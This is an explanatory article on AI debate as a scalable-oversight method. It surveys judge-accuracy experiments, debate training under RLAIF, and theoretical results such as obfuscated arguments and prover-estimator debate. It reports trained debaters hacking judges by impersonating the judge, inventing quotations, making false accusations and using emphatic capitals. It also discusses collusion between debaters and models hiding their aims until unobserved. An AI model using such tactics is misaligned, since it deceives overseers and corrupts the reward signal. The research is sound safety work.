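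Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in human consultancy. The average judge in a human consultancy would have scored better by declaring 50% and stopping immediately, even though judges picked the right answer 74% of the time. Confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores more than correct verdicts raised them. Human judges' confidence was more useful in Khan and colleagues' debates. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

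Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and took a majority vote on its verdicts. Three votes raised accuracy by 4 points, eliminating 19% of the judge's errors, and further votes didn't help. The error rate before voting must therefore have been about 21%. If the three verdicts had been independent, with the same chance of error on every question, voting would have cut it to about 11%, so the judge evidently repeated many of its mistakes.

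In consultancy, the same procedure lowered accuracy by up to half a point, as would be expected if a dishonest consultant misleads the judge in the same way each time.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate can easily help when a story is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can show the judge evidence from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a less capable model. They compared debate with consultancy and with having the judge answer alone.

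Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without hidden information, the results against the judge alone were mixed. The comparison with the judge alone matters more for supervision, because debate extends what the judge can supervise only if it leaves the judge better informed.

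Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when the researchers choose which side the consultant argues. A judge that always believes such a consultant is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argues for its own answer and is right on 74% of questions, the same judge is right 74% of the time, and debate has to beat that. Kenton and colleagues also let the debater or consultant choose which answer to defend, and judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

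### A critic that knows more and a judge that checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used the harder version of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The next table shows how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained when the critic was added. It also shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which, according to a reviewing model, the judge had done its own checking. The Qwen and gpt-oss pairs worked on programming problems, and the other pairs worked on grid puzzles.

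| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (p < 0.001) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 (p < 0.01) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 (p < 0.01) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% | 53% |

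With the simpler judge prompt described earlier, the gain in the first row was smaller but still significant. The last two results are not significant. Spending more computation on consultancy did not make up for the lack of a critic. On the programming problems, giving judges a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate.

The researchers conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's objections. An example shows why both conditions could matter. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones. A judge that repeats the critic's opinion rejects the same percentages. If the judge instead tests each objection, and upholds 90% of the sound objections and 10% of the unsound ones, it rejects 72% of the wrong solutions and only 2% of the right ones. The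 judge still misses the 20% of wrong solutions that the critic did not object to, unless it finds those flaws itself.

The measured scores fit this account. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The critics erred mostly by missing flaws, and a judge that checks only objections can't catch those. So on these tasks, the critic's ability to spot mistakes seems to roughly limit how much the judge can improve.

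The critic's opinion was about as accurate as the final verdict, but the judge is still needed because the critic is also one of the strong systems under supervision. These critics had no particular incentive to mislead. If a critic had such an incentive, checking its objections would matter more than it did here.

The five pairs can't show which condition matters more, because the same two pairs failed to meet both. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference. The researchers present their rule as a hypothesis and recommend testing the critic and the judge on the intended task before relying on debate.

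In the successful pairs, judges that read only the opening statements agreed with judges that read the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. The benefit came from a single independent criticism, so these results don't test the original idea that a long exchange can narrow a complicated dispute to one simple step. A longer exchange may matter more when the judge can't check the first objection.

### People learn more than models do

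Judges in most of these experiments began without a strong opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested what happens when judges start with a false belief. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They chose between two narrower statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

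Participants' accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the final score is less than 8 points above guessing. The two groups also started about 10 points apart, which makes their changes hard to compare. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the difference of about 9 points between their final scores could easily be chance.

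*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides better evidence for the same conclusion. Its human judges assessed claims about Covid in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage of about 10 points in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01). Among judges who started with mainstream views, those who stayed wrong were also more likely to become more confident after consultancy than after debate.

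The model judges in the study of false beliefs gave mixed results. The table shows their percentage accuracy when the researchers gave them no initial belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | 0.068 |
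| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < 0.01 |

In debate, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are significant. Claude Sonnet 4's 6.3-point drop in debate could be chance, but its drop in consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, is significant (p = 0.041). Its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods, so reading persuasive text of any kind may make this judge less accurate.

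One possible explanation for the difference between people and models is that less information was hidden from the models. The larger models probably knew most of the relevant facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. People knew less and could learn from it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judges could not have known the story's contents, and they benefited from debate much more.

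Gemma had more room to improve than the others, so its result needs another explanation. The researchers suggest that small models are poor at evaluating a strong debater's arguments. They note that Kenton and colleagues also saw debate reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. A judge may therefore do best when it knows less than the debaters but can still check what they write. Human judges complicate this idea, since the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest. The experiment did not vary the gap directly.

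The study may also underestimate how much debate can help model judges, because some of them were not much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers used a system prompt to assign judges true or false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.25% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o's from 53.79% to 60.86% (p = 0.022). But the prompt also told the judges to revise their assigned belief if given strong reasons, so the gains may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

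### Several judges for one debate

The researchers also combined the verdicts of several human judges. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Accuracy was highest when votes were weighted by each judge's stated confidence, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases are significant (p = 0.028).

The advantage of weighting is very small. The percentages are consistent with 72 group decisions, which would mean the weighted vote was right in 47 and the simple vote in 45. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate, and voting added only a few points. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not help either, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

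Discussion was riskier among model judges. The researchers gave some judges on each panel a true belief and others a false one. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge alone in holding the right answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while a judge alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one in 17.7%. With seven copies, correct minority judges changed their answer in 16.5% of cases and mistaken ones in 8.6%.

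This could mean that wrong arguments were more persuasive, which would count against the claim that lies are easier to refute. It could also mean that the judges held the false beliefs more firmly because of how the prompt introduced them. The evidence is weak in any case, since in the three-judge panels without a required consensus, the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22).

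The pattern reversed when the panel's judges ran on different models. On these mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave in to the majority in 11.1% of cases when they were correct and 27.8% when they were mistaken. Discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), whereas requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the different models may not explain the whole gain.

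### Letting the experts settle the dispute

If a judge is too weak to follow a dispute between experts, the experts could try to resolve it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two strong models that have given different answers to difficult exam questions. In each turn, the models look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step they disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

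The researchers selected questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right. The scores below are percentages averaged over three tests, two pairs of experts and two weak judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B).

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0 |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1 |
| Better expert alone | 64.6 |

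Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, experts and judge, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate did very badly here. One of the two experts was always right, so choosing between them by coin toss would have given 50% accuracy.

The result depended on the judge's ability. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength for one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Collaboration led debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Stronger judges could presumably tell which expert had the better argument, so they lost useful information when the experts stopped contradicting each other. These differences are small and come from one pair of experts, so they only hint at how strong a judge must be for debate to work better than collaboration.

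Weak judges did better with collaboration largely because the experts usually ended up agreeing, which left the judges almost nothing to decide. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two experts ended in agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer on 605 of those 607. A vote between the experts would have given the same answer whenever they agreed. On average, the judge would also have been right slightly more often if it had always trusted the better expert, but it would have needed to know which one that was.

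The method therefore improves the answer that reaches the judge without giving the judge much power to reject it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they warn that two experts can agree on a wrong answer. If the experts shared an aim that conflicted with the judge's, their agreement would hide the dispute that debate is meant to expose.

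## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's verdict

In most of the experiments so far, a verdict settled one question and left the debaters as they were. The original proposal went further. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to learn by *self-play*, in which a model plays both sides of a game against itself many times. The judge's verdict then serves as a *reward*, a number that a training program uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses this loop:

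1. The program gives the model a question.
2. One copy of the model, called Alice, writes a solution. Another copy, Bob, criticises it.
3. A weaker judge model reads the question and the debate, and accepts or rejects Alice's final answer. It does this eight times.
4. The share of acceptances is Alice's reward, and Bob gets the rest. If the judge accepts the answer six times out of eight, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
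5. The program adjusts the model so that arguments with above-average rewards become more likely. The updated model then plays both sides on the next question.

Suppose Alice tries the price problem several times. Her solutions that end on 192 earn 0.9 on average, and those that end on 200 earn 0.3. The update makes 192 more likely, although nobody has told the program that 192 is right. Developers could therefore train models on questions that have no answer key. But if clever defences of 200 earned 0.95, the same update would teach the model to write more of them.

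### Why an accurate judge can fail during training

A judge that is accurate on ordinary arguments may still be fooled by rare ones that exploit its weaknesses. Training debaters to win the verdict can make those arguments common, because it reinforces whatever earns the most reward. Winning this way instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*. It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

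A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are right, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Another 39.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 10% of those. The last 0.1% are wrong but contain a trick, such as a statement that the judge has already approved the answer, and the judge accepts 99% of those. In each training step, the share of each kind of solution grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

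| Training steps | Right solutions | Solutions the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| 155 | 50.1% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 13.6% | 98.5% |

The judge gives the right verdict on 92.9% of solutions at the start and about 14% after 200 steps, although the judge has not changed. A developer who saw only the last column would think training was going well.

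Averaging eight verdicts from the same judge makes the reward less noisy, but the average reward is still 0.99 for the trick and 0.95 for a right solution. Basing the reward on the majority verdict of three judges can work better. If the judges made independent mistakes, the trick would take about 917 steps to become as common as right solutions, instead of 155. If the trick worked on only one of three different judges, and the other two treated it like any other wrong solution, the majority would accept it 19% of the time and training would remove it. Training could still find another trick that works on two of the judges, and the correlated errors described earlier make such tricks more likely to exist.

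People have systematic weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even trained court judges make errors in statistical reasoning and give too much weight to the first figure they hear. It tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage in debates with known answers. It also cites research on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

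Debate is meant to reduce the reward for using the trick. If Bob exposes it and the judge then accepts it only half the time, right solutions receive more reward and training eliminates the trick. But training also rewards Bob when the judge rejects right solutions, so he can learn tricks of his own.

### What honest play is supposed to win

Formal work on debate is about which strategies win when both sides play well. In an *equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Debate would work as intended if honest play won in equilibrium.

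One result in the 2018 paper assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge can take only a *polynomial* number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can confirm any answer that has a short proof, and questions with such answers form the class NP. By judging a debate, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

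The drawback is that the honest debater may need an exponential number of steps, which no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. The method is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

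Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. They start from the same input, so their records must first differ at some step. The judge can find that step by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate, each time asking both debaters for the state of the calculation at the midpoint. Twenty such questions, which the honest debater can answer after running the calculation only once, narrow the dispute to one step, which the judge checks.

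This works only if the honest debater has a procedure it can carry out step by step. A trained model may recognise a right answer without having such a procedure, much as an experienced doctor may recognise an illness before they can justify the diagnosis.

### An argument whose flaw neither side can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators can get correct answers from experts. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion and neither debater can find the flaw.

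For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder isn't 1, so the honest debater knows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal any factors.

If 8,633 is not prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 92, because its square root is just under 93. The dishonest debater splits its claim that the number is prime into two statements: there is no factor from 2 to 47, and there is none from 48 to 92. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. If it challenges the first, the judge will find that statement true, and the dishonest debater will win. The only factor in the range is 89, so an opponent that had to guess a single number would have a 1 in 91 chance of being right.

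Trying all 91 numbers is easy. With a 600-digit number, there could be around 10³⁰⁰ candidates, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen number of that size in a reasonable time. The liar may not know the factors either. In the earlier debate about the number of primes below a million, the honest debater always knew which half to challenge because it could count the primes in each, but here it does not.

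In this example, the honest debater could still win by showing the judge the remainder test. The problem is harder to avoid when the honest debater's reason for doubt is something the judge can't check, such as a pattern learned from millions of examples. The judge also can't reject every argument the opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest opponent could say the same of a sound argument.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

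*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) changes the second player's task. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* gives each a probability of being true, without having to name a false one. The prover then chooses an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

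Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows there is a factor somewhere, so it might give each range a 99% chance of containing none. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't pick out an estimate that is clearly wrong. If it had a real proof for one range, it could challenge the 99% estimate for that range as too low and win.

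Brown-Cohen and Irving show that the protocol rewards honesty at equilibrium, even when the prover and the estimator have similar computing power. The result assumes, among other things, that an honest prover knows how to answer the smaller claims correctly. It also assumes *stability*, which roughly means that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

A long chain of reasoning can easily fail the stability condition. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90.5% chance. At 99% per step this falls to 36.6%, and at 98% to 13.3%. An estimator could therefore defeat a sound argument by lowering every estimate so slightly that the prover would struggle to show any of them was wrong. An argument with three independent lines of evidence, any two of which are enough, is much more stable.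 Lowering each line from 99% to 98% changes the conclusion's probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol still discourages dishonesty, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a true answer. So the protocol may be of little use on questions whose only known arguments are long and unstable.

An equilibrium result also doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play this game on long texts with answers that a program could check. They describe the incentives as misaligned in practice, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

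### Training debaters on hidden texts

Early attempts to train debaters used questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, as in the experiments with hidden stories. Radhakrishnan (2023) reported one of the first in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Radhakrishnan found no significant increase in the judge's accuracy.

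The later study, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, did find that the judge became more accurate when it read debates by the trained model. Each question had two possible answers, and a debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. The researchers trained the model on pairs of arguments, raising the probability of the one more likely to persuade the judge. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

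That result concerns how well a judge chooses between two answers assigned to the debaters. It doesn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, since the debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend.

### Debate training in mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests this directly. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts provide the reward. Alice and Bob were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used an answer key only to measure results.

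In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it without hearing from Bob. A third version replaced the judge with the answer key, to show roughly how well training could work with perfect verdicts. The table shows the highest accuracy Alice reached on questions outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without debate | 72.6% |
| Judge, after debate | 74.7% |
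| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The 45% is a rough figure because the researchers combined three training runs for the baseline and four for debate, but had only one for the answer key. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

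After accuracy peaked in the baseline, the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The researchers measured how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *a* is the number of right answers accepted, *b* wrong answers rejected, *c* wrong answers accepted and *d* right answers rejected, it is

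(*ab* − *cd*) / √[(*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.69. If training leads the judge to accept 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the total it accepts rises from 69 to 92, but its score falls to 0.29. The baseline followed this pattern, while under debate the score held steady for much longer.

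### What the models learned to write

In the baseline, Alice inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob, used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem faulty. She impersonated them in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

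In the debates with the standard judge, Alice dropped most of these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. Bob learned to point out steps she had actually skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. His prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm right solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did late in training, because he was rewarded for rejections and this outweighed the prompt.

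The reward could also override a harmful prompt. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training eventually raised her accuracy to about the same peak as before. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the test relatively mild. A model with a harmful aim from earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only given an instruction.

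Hacking also seemed easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training questions, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new questions. The gap between performance on training questions and new ones grew less for the model trained to convince the judge. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical technique works on only some. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

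### When the critic hacks the judge

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then penalised him for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They warn that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. However, 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

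Even with a limit, Bob hacked a weaker judge, which the researchers had stopped from reasoning before its verdict and restricted to responses under 50 words. He invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the question and wrote in capitals for emphasis. A rebuttal from Alice helped this judge, but she began to use capitals and accusations too.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic hacked the judge for much of training.

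| | Google DeepMind experiment | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave much room for improvement | MATH, which the debaters had largely mastered |
| Longest text for the critic | 150 words | 768 tokens, over 500 words |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Fairly stable | Much less accurate after the first 50 steps |
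| Accuracy of the solutions | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |

Wells and colleagues' critic learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotional language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and declared it incorrect in the second, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A judge as strong as the debaters showed the same trend, though more slowly.

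Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, as they did here, because the reward can teach Alice to be right even if the judge rejects most right solutions, as long as right solutions still earn more than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, Alice still does better by being right. If both rates fell to 5%, the reward would no longer favor right solutions. Wells and colleagues showed results from a single run of each method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

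The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the word limit explains the different outcomes, but Google DeepMind's early trials point that way. The game also encourages this behaviour, because the critic is rewarded for rejections whether or not they are justified. Wells and colleagues' critic also spoke last. A penalty for false objections would remove some of the incentive, but someone would have to identify them, which is the same problem the judge already faces.

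### Why debate stopped short of the answer key

Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training. The researchers do not know why, but when they compared earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob, they found that both had mostly stopped improving by then.

In one experiment, Alice was kept fixed and only Bob was trained, using the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions fairly well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So Bob can learn to recognise a mistake that he can't get the judge to accept. The judge may rarely change its verdict in response to his arguments, or its verdicts may vary too much for him to learn what persuades it. In either case, a better critic would not be enough to close the gap.

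It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary trials at Google DeepMind, critics that did not train alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than the baseline, and the researchers conclude that training both is essential. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who simulated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. In that experiment, having a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. This method can't produce behaviour that the model almost never shows, so it may understate both what a critic can learn and how badly it can hack the judge.

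All these results come from questions with definite answers. The researchers expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when correctness is a matter of judgment. Developers most need this kind of supervision for those questions, because they have no answer key to train on.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has warned for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation. In gustaf's published transcript (*Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky opens by saying that current human institutions, or any close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signals strong disagreement.

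In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky raises the objections that bear most directly on debate. He argues that human raters make predictable errors, so a system that becomes extremely good at earning their approval will learn to exploit those errors, as in the toy calculation above. More training makes the problem worse, and a more capable system can find weaknesses that no one has thought to test for. He also argues that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so people could not rely on setting one against another. Finally, he doubts that rewarding a behaviour gives a system the goal its trainers intended. A debater could argue honestly in training because honesty wins there, and do something else once it could get away with it.

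Irving argues that the judge doesn't need to be as capable as the debaters, because the critic becomes more capable along with the system it criticises. The debaters also can't both earn more by colluding, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Yudkowsky's objection still holds only if the debaters care about something outside the game, which he expects of advanced systems.

Irving and his co-authors don't claim that debate is sufficient by itself. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) say it would also need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training has explored enough of the possible strategies that a model can't hold back a better one. With these, they argue, debate would solve *outer alignment*, meaning that the reward would correctly describe what people want. Their argument also relies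 on using the system where some errors are tolerable. Yudkowsky most fears a single catastrophic error, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could keep a superintelligent system in such a setting.

The training experiments can't settle this, because the judge and the debaters were close in ability. Google DeepMind's judge solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself, and the model trained through debate peaked at 74.7%. The judge and the debaters also had similar designs and training. The results still give both sides some support. An opponent kept a weaker judge reliable for longer, as Irving would hope, but the critic hacked the judge whenever the rules allowed it, as Yudkowsky would expect.

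Irving is optimistic about the method, but he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. He considered AI companies' alignment plans plausible but saw little evidence that they would work for superintelligence.
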